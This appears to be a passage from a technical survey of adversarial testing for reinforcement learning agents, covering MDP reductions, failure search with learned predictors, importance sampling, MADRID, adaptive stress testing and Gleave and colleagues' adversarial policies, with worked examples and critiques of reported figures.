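Here $x_t$ is the disturbance that the tester applies at step $t$, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's movement, and $p$ is its probability in the state $s_t$. The search loses reward for every improbable disturbance it uses, so among the failures it can reach it favours the most plausible. (Corso and colleagues print this as a cost to minimise but leave out the minus sign that the logarithm would then need. Anyone who copied their formula literally would favour improbable disturbances.)

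### Models with one agent and with several

Standen and colleagues also record which formal model each paper uses. The basic one is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and a reward function $r$. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP has one decision-maker, who sees the whole state.

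The other models add decision-makers, hide part of the state, or do both. When agents cannot see the state itself, the model includes a set of possible observations $\Omega_i$ for each agent $i$ and a function $O$ that gives the probability of each observation.

| Model | Components | Decision-makers | What each one sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process (MDP) | $S, A, P, r$ | One | The state | One |
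| Partially observable MDP (POMDP) | $S, A, P, \Omega, O, r$ | One | An observation | One |
| Decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) | $I, S, \{A_i\}, P, \{\Omega_i\}, O, r$ | Several | Its own observation | One, shared by all |
| Stochastic game (SG) | $I, S, \{A_i\}, P, \{r_i\}$ | Several | The state | One each |
| Partially observable stochastic game (POSG) | $I, S, \{A_i\}, P, \{\Omega_i\}, O, \{r_i\}$ | Several | Its own observation | One each |

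$I$ is the set of agents. In the models with several agents, the next state depends on all their actions together. Many papers, including *Adversarial Policies*, use "Markov game" for what Standen and colleagues call a "stochastic game".

Of these five models, Standen and colleagues accept only the SG and the POSG for natural adversarial examples. They rule out the single-agent models, and also the Dec-POMDP, because its agents share one reward and so cannot be working against each other. Several papers nevertheless use an MDP for such an attack, and there is a sound reason to do so.

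### Fixing the victim turns the game into an MDP

Begin with a stochastic game between a victim and an attacker. In state $s$ the victim takes action $a$, the attacker takes action $a'$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a, a')$. Now freeze the victim's policy, with parameters $\theta$, so that in state $s$ it always takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The attacker doesn't know which action the victim will take, but the probabilities no longer change. Averaging over the victim's possible actions gives

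$$P_\theta(s' \mid s, a') = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, a')$$

The right-hand side depends only on the current state and the attacker's action, which is what an MDP requires. The rewards average in the same way. For an attacker whose reward is the negative of the victim's,

$$r'(s, a') = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(s, a, a')$$

The attacker therefore faces an ordinary MDP with states $S$, actions $A'$, transitions $P_\theta$ and reward $r'$, in which the frozen victim is part of the environment. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker. Query access to the victim is enough, because running the victim produces samples from $P_\theta$.

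Standen and colleagues are right that an MDP cannot represent two parties who both make choices. But once the victim's policy is fixed, only the attacker has choices left to make, so the papers are right to use an MDP. *Adversarial Policies* sets out this reduction explicitly, starting from a two-player Markov game and ending with a single-player MDP. The survey's table lists it under SG and Pan and colleagues' white-box attack under MDP because the two papers started from different models, although both attackers solve the same type of problem.

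Similarly, a Dec-POMDP can model an attack when the attacker controls several agents that share the aim of making a frozen victim fail, and each agent sees only its own observations. Because the victim is frozen, only the attacker's agents still make choices. Although their purpose is hostile, they form a cooperative team with one reward, as a Dec-POMDP requires.

A small invented game shows what the reduction does. A victim has to get past an opponent, who can either stand in the way or lie down. The victim sees this and either runs straight on or swerves. The opponent's chances of winning are:

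| Opponent | Victim runs | Victim swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Stands | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Lies down | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Lying down looks like a foolish way to block anybody. But suppose the frozen victim runs with probability 0.9 when the opponent stands and only 0.4 when it lies down, perhaps because it never met an opponent on the ground in training. Averaging over the victim's actions gives the opponent's chance of winning with each choice:

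$$\text{Stand: } 0.9 \times 0.50 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.53$$

$$\text{Lie down: } 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.61$$

In the attacker's MDP, lying down is the better action. This is entirely because of how this victim reacts. Against a victim that always ran, lying down would win only 10% of the time and standing would win 50%. The break-even point is a victim that runs from a prone opponent about 49% of the time, and any victim that runs more often than that makes standing the better choice. (The game is loosely modelled on one in *Adversarial Policies*, where an adversary learned to beat a runner without ever standing up.)

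Liu and colleagues extend the model to an attacker with only partial control of the opponent, as after an incomplete hijacking. At each step the opponent follows the attacker's policy with probability $\epsilon$ and its original policy otherwise. In the invented game, an opponent whose original policy is to stand wins with probability $0.53 + 0.08\,\epsilon$, so half control yields 57%. For any game with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, they prove that the victim's expected total reward changes by no more than $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, so with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is informative only if the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose, especially when the discount factor is close to 1.

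### When the victim learns, remembers or sees only part of the state

The reduction depends on $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ staying the same. If the victim learns from its defeats, $P_\theta$ shifts between episodes and the attacker faces a game again. In the example, running is the victim's better reply to either posture. A victim that learned well would always run, so the attacker would go back to standing and win 50% of the time. The 61% figure measures a weakness in one frozen policy and is weak evidence of how hard the game is.

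To capture the contest between an adapting victim and an adapting attacker, Pan and colleagues write down the problem

$$\max_\theta \min_{\theta'} J(\theta, \theta')$$

where $J$ is the victim's expected reward and $\theta'$ stands for the parameters of the attacker's policy. The victim looks for the policy that does best against whichever attacker is worst for it. Liu and colleagues use the inner part of this problem to measure how robust a victim is. Its *exploitability* is the negative of the reward it still obtains against the worst attacker, so a lower number is better. Taking the victim's chance of winning as its reward, the frozen victim in the example has an exploitability of −0.39, and the one that always runs has −0.50.

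Pan and colleagues leave the full problem to future work and instead retrain the grid agent against a frozen, trained adversary. This is the same reduction with the roles swapped, since averaging over a fixed attacker's actions leaves the victim with an MDP. The reduced problem is much easier to solve, but Liu and colleagues warn that the victim may overfit to the attacker it trained against. Suppose the victim in the example retrains only against opponents that lie down. It learns to run from them every time, but because it never meets a standing opponent, its behavior against one may change. If it comes to run from a standing opponent half the time, standing wins $0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 65\%$. The retrained victim would be safe from the original attack but easier to beat than before.

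A learning victim also opens up a different kind of attack. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker alters the policy of another agent, the victim's peer, while the victim is still adapting to it. The aim is to make the victim adopt a particular policy, so this is an action-targeted attack that works through ordinary moves in a shared environment:

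$$\min_{\pi_1} \; \mathrm{Cost}(\pi_1, \pi_1^0) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{Opt}_2^{\epsilon}(\pi_1) \subseteq \Pi_2^\dagger(\pi_1)$$

The peer's original policy is $\pi_1^0$ and its altered policy is $\pi_1$. $\mathrm{Opt}_2^{\epsilon}(\pi_1)$ is the set of policies that are optimal or nearly optimal for the victim when the peer follows $\pi_1$, and $\Pi_2^\dagger(\pi_1)$ is the set of victim policies that the attacker would accept. The attacker changes the peer's policy as little as possible while ensuring that every policy in $\mathrm{Opt}_2^{\epsilon}(\pi_1)$ is also in $\Pi_2^\dagger(\pi_1)$. The attack works through the victim's learning, so it would not work on a victim whose policy is frozen, and it falls outside the survey's scope for the same reason.

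The reduction to an MDP can fail even for a frozen victim if the victim has a memory. In three of the four games in *Adversarial Policies*, the victims use LSTM networks, which carry an internal memory $h$ from one step to the next. Such a victim's policy is $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, h)$, but the paper's reduction includes only the state $s$. Treating the pair $(s, h)$ as the state repairs the reduction, but the attacker cannot see $h$, so its problem becomes a POMDP. An attacker may therefore do better if it also has a memory, from which it can infer what the victim has stored. The paper's attacks on these victims often succeeded anyway, so the omission doesn't undermine the results, but the MDP is an approximation for most of the experiments.

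Limited observation has a similar effect. If a memoryless victim sees only an observation $o$, the attacker averages over observations as well as actions:

$$P_\theta(s' \mid s, a') = \sum_o O(o \mid s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\, P(s' \mid s, a, a')$$

This is still an MDP for an attacker who sees the whole state, even if the victim sees only part of it. An attacker who doesn't see the whole state, such as a forklift driver who cannot see round the shelves, faces a POMDP.

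Rules about when the attacker may act need similar care. Pan and colleagues' adversary may disconnect a line only once every $k$ steps, so the state must include the number of steps since its last attack for the process to be Markov. Their description of the state mentions the network's layout, generation, demand and line flows, but not this count. Someone reimplementing the attack should add it if the simulator doesn't already supply it.

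### Failure search needs no sequential model

The table's MDP label fits failure search least well. The search involves only a starting condition $x$ and an outcome $c(x, Z)$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. $Z$ stands for all the randomness in the victim and its environment, which the tester can neither see nor control. The quantity of interest is the probability of failure from a given start:

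$$f_*(x) = \Pr\big[\,c(x, Z) = 1\,\big]$$

This description has no intermediate states or transitions because the tester does nothing between the start and the outcome. The victim may well have trained in an MDP, but the search treats the whole episode as a single experiment. The search would work equally well on a victim with memory or partial observations, since $Z$ and $c$ account for these complications.

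A sequential model becomes useful once the tester intervenes during the episode. Corso and colleagues describe two ways to do so. The tester can fix the whole sequence of disturbances in advance and search over sequences. This requires very little from the simulator but scales badly, since ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps give $10^{50}$ sequences. Alternatively, the tester can model the problem as an MDP and learn a policy that picks each disturbance based on the current state. A policy handles long episodes and chance events better, but training one can take many runs and usually requires access to the simulator's state at every step.

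The survey's framework column also lists the model for Pan and colleagues' black-box attack as "Failure-MDP". Pan and colleagues call it an "adversary MDP", though the survey's name may come from an earlier version of their paper. It is the MDP derived above, with the victim's policy inside the transitions and the victim's reward negated. They also use it for their white-box attack, which the table lists under "MDP", so both labels refer to the same model. The only difference is that the agent inside $P_\theta$ is the target in the white-box attack and a substitute in the black-box attack.

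## Searching for starting conditions under which an agent fails

Random testing works badly on an agent that rarely fails. A tester who ran the median humanoid agent in Uesato et al. for 300,000 random episodes, more than it took to train, would have a 6.5% chance of never seeing a fall. Failure search needs fewer episodes because it chooses each one's starting conditions.

### Choosing the next start

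As before, $x$ is the start, $Z$ the hidden randomness, $C = c(x, Z)$ the outcome (1 for a failure) and $f_*(x)$ the probability of failure from $x$. The tester can easily draw ordinary starts from the environment's own distribution $P_X$, for instance by generating random tracks. Running the agent takes more effort, especially if it means sending out a real car with a safety driver.

If the tester knew $f_*$, the best strategy would be to run the agent repeatedly from $x_*$, the start with the highest failure probability. Runs from the same start can end differently because $Z$ is different each time. This strategy needs $1/f_*(x_*)$ runs on average to find a failure, and no strategy can expect to need fewer, because no run can fail with a probability above $f_*(x_*)$. If the agent fails from its worst start one time in 20, the tester should expect to need 20 runs.

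A real tester has only an estimate $f$, which comes from a failure probability predictor (AVF). The start with the highest estimate may be hard to find, and the predictor may be badly wrong about it, in which case a tester who kept repeating that start might never see a failure. Uesato and colleagues therefore draw a large batch of ordinary starts, score them all with $f$, and run the agent once from the start with the highest estimate. If the agent doesn't fail, they draw a new batch. Every start comes from $P_X$, so any failure they find is one that the environment could have produced by itself.

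The batch size controls how much the search relies on the predictor. Uesato and colleagues used batches of 1,000 starting conditions for a driving agent and 10,000 for the humanoid, without tuning either number. They later tried batches ten times smaller and ten times larger. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure.

| Batch size | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
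| A tenth of the original | 23 | 173 |
| Original | 5 | 33 |
| Ten times the original | 3 | 11 |

Larger batches helped in both cases, so these predictors could be trusted more than they were in the original settings. The same may not be true of a worse predictor.

### Learning the predictor from weaker agents

The finished humanoid agent fails far too rarely to train a predictor by running the agent many times and recording which starts led to failure. Running it for 300,000 episodes would yield about three failures.

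The *continuation approach* avoids this problem by using records from training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. Each record includes a description $\theta$ of the agent, which gives the stage of training and the amount of random noise, if any, that the training algorithm added to the agent's actions. A network learns to predict failure from $x$ and $\theta$. Uesato and colleagues discarded the earliest episodes, when the agents failed very frequently, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

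All this assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. In the ideal case, the failure probability splits into two factors:

$$f_*(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here $g$ describes how hard the start is and $h$ how weak the agent is. If an earlier version of the agent fails 100 times as often as the finished one, it provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The predictor may still get $h$ badly wrong for the finished agent, but this doesn't affect the search, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ranking of starts unchanged.

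Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, and the approach can fail if new kinds of failure appear late in training. Suppose an early driving agent crashes on sharp bends. The finished agent handles bends well but has learned to drive faster, and now brakes too late at the end of long straights. A predictor trained on the early crashes would keep selecting sharp bends for testing. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the old and new failures look nothing alike.

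For the humanoid, they added a partial safeguard. The predictor compares a new starting pose with the 32 most similar recorded poses and assigns a higher failure probability when none of them is close, so unfamiliar poses get tested more often than they would based on the records alone.

The survey by Standen and colleagues classifies failure search as having no transfer attack. This is debatable, because the predictor learns from earlier versions of the agent and the tester then uses it against the final version. But this is at most transfer within a single training run, not between separately trained agents.

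### How much faster it found failures

Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in each of two simulated tasks. In the driving task, 12 numbers set the shape of the track, and the agent failed if it hit a wall. In the humanoid task, the agent started in a given pose and had to stay standing. The poses came from runs in which a separate agent had stayed upright, so a competent agent could survive every start. The survey's table lists only D4PG, which the humanoid agents used. The driving agents used an actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy and a value function together.

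| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to a failure, guided search: median (range) | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Episodes to a failure, random testing: median (range) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Time for guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Time for random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |

The guided search was 27 times faster in the driving task and 61 times faster for the humanoid, including the time to train the predictor. These speedups are much smaller than the reductions in the number of episodes because simulated episodes run quickly and training the predictor takes a fixed amount of time. With a physical robot, needing fewer episodes would matter more.

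Random testing is a weak baseline, so they also tried *prioritised replay*, a natural first choice, which reruns the starts that caused failures during training, most recent first. For the humanoid, it needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, roughly a tenth of what random testing needed. However, an agent can learn to handle the particular starts it trained on and still have the underlying weakness. For one of the five humanoids, none of the old failures happened again, so the search fell back on random testing and needed about 220,000 episodes in total.

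In the driving task, replay found no failures. The agents had trained on tracks with sharper bends than usual, so fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that the ordinary generator could produce, and the finished agents survived all of those tracks.

### Estimating how often the agent fails

A single failure helps a developer to fix an agent, but someone deciding whether to release it needs to know the overall failure probability $p$. Testing only the worst starts would greatly exaggerate $p$. *Importance sampling* corrects for this: the tester draws starts from a proposal distribution $q$ that favours hard ones, and gives each failure a weight $W_t$ that cancels the bias:

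$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} W_t\,C_t, \qquad W_t = \frac{p_X(x_t)}{q(x_t)}$$

Here $p_X$ is the density of ordinary starts. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that gives some chance to every start from which the agent can fail, but a poor choice makes it very erratic. Uesato and colleagues prove that the least erratic choice is

$$q(x) \propto \sqrt{f_*(x)}\;p_X(x)$$

In practice, the predictor's estimate $f$ replaces $f_*$. Sampling from $q$ doesn't require running the agent. One draws an ordinary start, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise draws again.

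Suppose the predictor is perfect, 99% of starts are easy, with a failure probability of 0.000001, and 1% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.01.

| | Easy starts | Hard starts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary starts | 99% | 1% |
| Failure probability $f$ | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| $\sqrt{f}$ | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Share of ordinary starts × $\sqrt{f}$ | 0.00099 | 0.00100 |
| Share under the proposal | 49.7% | 50.3% |
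| Weight of each failure | 1.99 | 0.0199 |

The tester now draws hard starts about half the time instead of 1% of the time. Random testing would produce a failure about once in 9,900 episodes, and the proposal produces one about once in 200, or roughly 50 times as often. The gain in accuracy is smaller because a failure from an easy start counts 100 times as much as one from a hard start, so the occasional failure from an easy start moves the estimate a lot. The tester needs about 26 times fewer episodes to match the accuracy of random testing.

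Sampling in proportion to the square root of $f$ gives a lower-variance estimate than sampling in proportion to $f$ itself. With $f$, the tester would draw hard starts 99% of the time and see nearly twice as many failures as with the square root. But a failure from an easy start would have a weight of about 101, and the variance of the estimate would be no lower than with random testing. The square root favors starts where failures are common while still sampling enough of those where they are rare.

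To estimate $p$ to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 episodes for driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing, a 14-fold reduction. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 compared with 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. These reductions are much smaller than those for failure search, which can stop after finding one failure, whereas an estimate of $p$ must account for every kind of failure.

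An estimate is also more vulnerable to failures that the predictor misses. If the predictor gives a dangerous kind of start a score near zero, the tester will rarely draw it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues argue that predictors trained on weaker agents tend instead to give scores that are too high. They also suggest running random testing alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

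They used the same estimator to choose between 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular points in training. With random testing, 36 of the 50 had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so these could not be ranked. The guided estimator picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one picked by random testing. The versions did not improve steadily, so taking the last one would have been a poor strategy.

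### What later search methods require

Later methods differ mostly in what the tester has to supply. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the training log, but much more of it. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) replaces the log with the tester's own judgement of which starts are hard, and compares the result with fuzzers such as MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, which repeatedly alter earlier tests. Two other methods disturb the episode as it runs. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applies the method of that name to an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a generative method. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents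 MADRID, which looks for bad starting positions in team games.

| Method | What the tester chooses | What the tester needs besides the ability to run the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Starting condition | Starts and outcomes from training |
| DreamTest | Starting condition | A record of every step of training |
| Prior Random Testing (Lin and colleagues) | Starting condition | A view of which starts are hard |
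| MDPFuzz and CureFuzz | Starting condition | States, rewards and preliminary runs |
| Adaptive stress testing | A disturbance at each step | The probability of each disturbance |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | A whole sequence of disturbances | Their probabilities and a graded measure of failure |
| MADRID | Starting positions | Other policies for comparison |

### Getting more from the training log

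Old training records can mislead, because the agent keeps improving after its failures are logged. When Xu and colleagues reran logged starts with the finished agents, the outcome changed for 2% of starts in a parking task, 8% for a humanoid and 10% in a driving task. Most logged episodes were successes, so these figures understate the problem. From their counts, roughly 60% of the logged failures in the first two tasks, and nearly 40% in the driving task, were no longer failures. Some of the changes will be due to chance, as each rerun was a single episode. The original predictor has some protection because it takes the stage of training as an input. INDAGO, a later method by Biagiola and Tonella, learns only from starts and outcomes, without that input.

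DreamTest adds a *world model*, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold. It learns from the observations, actions and rewards at each logged step. Given a new start, it plays out $K$ imagined episodes, including the agent's actions, without running the agent or the simulator. The start's score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t e_{k,t}\,\hat{y}_{k,t}$$

where $e_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that imagined episode $k$ ends at step $t$, and $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that such an ending is a failure.

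Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 runs in the real simulator and counted only failures from starting conditions not already logged as failures. This matters because several search methods begin from known failures. In the driving task, one such search with DreamTest found about 37 failures per trial, but 33 were exact copies of known ones.

| New failures in 50 runs (mean of ten trials) | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
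|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with its best search method | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best rival predictor with its best search method | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Classifiers using only starts and outcomes, running the worst-scored starts | 2.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| Better of random testing and MDPFuzz | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

The third row is the closest to the original failure search. DreamTest's lead over the best rival on the humanoid could be chance, but the other two leads are statistically significant. Removing the imagined episodes more than halved the ranking score in the driving task, but the episodes added little for the humanoid. There, a simple classifier built on the same trained model ranked starts almost as well, probably because the starting pose largely decides whether the humanoid falls. A tester could therefore skip building a world model when the starting conditions mostly determine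 whether the agent fails.

All three agents failed fairly often, on 1.4% to 12.8% of the rerun starts. Nobody has yet shown that DreamTest keeps its advantage on an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes.

### Searching without a training log

An outside tester usually has no log, but may know what makes the task hard. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the task is harder when the cart starts near the edge of its range with the pole already tipping. Prior Random Testing starts with such cases and places each new test far from the earlier ones, gradually covering the whole range of starting conditions. It uses no rewards or information about the agent.

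Lin and colleagues tried it on four agents that each failed 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the average number of tests to the first failure.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
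| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

The last three methods use the agent's reward as a guide, and in Cart Pole they did several times worse than random testing. Every successful Cart Pole episode earns a reward of 500, so the reward can't be used to tell which successes were close to failure. In Mountain Car, where the agent must build up enough speed to climb a hill, low-reward starts surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz found them quickly. Prior Random Testing was slower there because the failures lay to one side of the region the testers had guessed. The counts also appear to leave out 2,000 preliminary runs that MDPFuzz and CureFuzz received.

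Lin and colleagues claim a saving of at least 50% over random testing in every task, which is doubtful for the humanoid. The humanoid failed in 112 of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 890 tests on average to find a failure. Their figure of 1,261 tests comes from only 20 trials and was probably high by chance. Compared with 890 tests, the saving is about 40%.

Other searches need more access to the agent or work only on some tasks. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), a genetic algorithm starts from random episodes and evolves them towards faults, guided partly by a learned estimate of fault probability. Lin and colleagues class it as white-box because it uses the agent's Q-values. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a depth-first search of the game Super Mario Bros to identify states worth testing,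 and reports safety violations by well-trained agents. This method works only if an ordinary search can solve the task.

### Disturbing the episode as it runs

The reward for adaptive stress testing given earlier is a way to find the most likely failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{such that} \quad s_t \in E$$

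where the $a_t$ are the tester's disturbances and $E$ is the set of failures. The simulator must let the tester set each disturbance and must return its probability. In this formulation the disturbances settle everything that happens, so there is no hidden $Z$. That is reasonable in a simulator whose random events the tester can control, but not in a warehouse. Lee also describes a version that finds failures in one system that do not occur in another, which would help a developer check whether an update has made an agent worse.

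A search for the single most likely failure can miss all the others. Delecki and colleagues train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce many different sequences of disturbances that cause failures. In each round, they keep the sequences that came closest to failure and train the model on them. In one test, a simulated lander missed its pad about six times in ten million runs. After 100,000 simulator runs, 67% of the diffusion model's sequences made the lander miss. Adaptive stress testing reached 91%, but its failures resembled only 3% of a reference set of failures, compared with 88% for the diffusion model. Collecting the reference set took two billion random runs, or about 520 days on one processor core.

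*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar result in traffic. Its diffusion model produced failures at a higher rate than the cross-entropy method in three of four scenarios, with a coverage of 0.80.

The lander and the other robotic systems that Delecki and colleagues tested followed hand-written rules and did not use reinforcement learning. In three of the four robotic tests, including the lander's, the disturbances were errors in what the controller observed. By the definitions used here, those are perturbation attacks, although the errors came from a model of sensor noise. A tester can use the same methods to find natural adversarial examples by limiting the disturbances to things like wind or the movements of other vehicles.

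### Finding bad positions in team games

In a team game, a loss from a given starting position may say nothing about the agent. Any football team will probably concede if an opposing striker begins with the ball in front of an empty goal. MADRID therefore looks for positions from which another policy would have done better. Its objective is *regret*, which Samvelyan and colleagues estimate as

$$\text{Regret}(x) = V_x(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V_x(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

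Here $\pi_T$ is the policy under test, $\pi_R$ is a reference policy, and $V_x(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is the average result for $\pi_A$ against $\pi_B$ from position $x$, counting 1 for a goal scored, −1 for a goal conceded and 0 for neither. The regret is 1 if the reference policy scores from a position where the tested policy does not. The formal model is a stochastic game with adjustable starting parameters.

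The victim was TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and, for each cell, stores the highest-regret position found so far with the ball starting there. At each step it takes a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, plays four short matches, and keeps the new position if its regret is higher. This is *quality-diversity search*, which looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one.

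The reference policies were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero, and in about 70% it scored against TiZero within 128 steps. TiZero passed to players who were plainly offside, shot into its own goal, and failed to tackle slow-moving opponents. The bots exposed about as much regret as the earlier versions of TiZero, so a tester without saved earlier versions could still use the method.

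These percentages should be read with care because four matches give a noisy estimate of regret, and a search that keeps the highest estimates will keep some that are high only by chance. MADRID also places the players at random, so some of the positions might never occur in a real match, whereas the original failure search drew its starting conditions from the environment's own distribution.

The search also took a lot of computing time. Each run took about eight and a half days on one graphics processor. Samvelyan and colleagues seem to describe three runs for each of the 51 reference policies, which would total about 1,300 processor-days.

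A search of this kind produces tests for one agent, and they may be of little use for the next. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of policies to select tests that are solvable, varied and generally difficult, so that a developer can reuse them on other agents. MADRID also searches only one side of the contest, because it changes the positions but keeps the reference policies fixed. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that few methods search both sides, because it is hard to keep two evolving opponents improving together.

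## Training an opponent against a fixed agent

Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies, which play against the victim for the whole episode and learn from the results which moves make it fail. Failure searches instead look for a bad starting condition or a harmful disturbance. With an adversarial policy, the tester doesn't need to choose where episodes start or know beforehand what a dangerous situation looks like.

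### The original attack

The victims were agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained for four two-player games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator:

- **You Shall Not Pass.** A humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line, and a humanoid blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there.
- **Kick and Defend.** One humanoid takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal.
- **Sumo Humans.** Two humanoids wrestle in a round arena, and the last one standing wins.
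- **Sumo Ants.** The same contest, between four-legged robots.

Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. An opponent can therefore change the victim's observations just by moving its limbs.

The victims had trained against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, 1.5% to 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. It used PPO and the win-or-lose reward described earlier, which has no term for confusing the victim.

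In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without the adversary touching it. The adversary in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground, and did better against the median victim than any normal goalkeeper. However, a limp or randomly moving goalkeeper can win 30% to 50% of games in Kick and Defend, so win rates there need to be compared with that baseline. In the other games, limp and random opponents won less than 1% of the time.

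The adversary would lose at once if it fell over in Sumo Humans, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, fewer than normal opponents won. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues changed a rule for both sumo games, because Bansal and colleagues had counted a game as a draw if a player fell before being touched. Under that rule, an adversary that made the victim fall without contact could not have won.

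The 86% figure is the best of five training runs, so a tester who trains one adversary should expect a lower win rate. When Guo and colleagues repeated the attack on You Shall Not Pass, the strongest of six adversaries won 84% of games, but on average the six won only about half. In two later papers that used the attack as a baseline, it won 60% and 51% of games. An attacker can train several adversaries and keep the best, so the higher figures are a fair measure of risk. But a new method that beats the average result of a rerun may not beat the original attack's best result.

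### Confusing the victim or outplaying it

A high win rate could mean that the adversary had become a good player. To rule this out, Gleave and colleagues masked the victim, a runner, by replacing its observation of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. Masking made the runner worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of games instead of 47%. But the masked runner won 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary behaved as before, so its wins against the unmasked runner must have come from what the runner observed and not from physical obstruction.

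Except in Kick and Defend, the victims coped well with limp and random opponents. These opponents were unfamiliar too, so their poor results rule out another explanation, that any unfamiliar opponent would have the same effect.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of the victims' networks during 20,000 steps against each opponent. They fitted a probability distribution to the activations from games against a normal opponent, then checked how likely the other activations were under it. Activations from games against the adversary were the least likely, but those from games against the random opponent were only slightly more likely, and the random opponent hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. Unusual activations therefore indicate that the victim is facing something unfamiliar, but they don't explain why it loses. They would also be an unreliable way to detect an adversary,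 because in Sumo Humans some normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent's.

The evidence that the size of the observation matters is weaker. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The adversary's joint positions make up 24 of those numbers in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, and the attack worked much better in Sumo Humans. But the four-legged robot in Sumo Ants is also harder to topple than the two-legged one in Sumo Humans, which could explain the difference. A cleaner test would keep the body the same and vary only how much of the opponent the victim can see.

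### Fine-tuning the victim and attacking again

The obvious defence is to train the victim further against the adversary. In the game You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate against the runner to around 10%. But a runner given this extra training only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. A runner trained against both, in separate games, did better, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from just under half before the extra training.

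Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the fine-tuned runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had. They also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. Fine-tuning had removed the weakness that let an opponent win without contact, so the new adversaries had to use a more ordinary tactic. Gleave and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign for repeated rounds of training. For testers, the new adversaries' success means that beating the old adversary is not enough to show that a retrained agent is robust.

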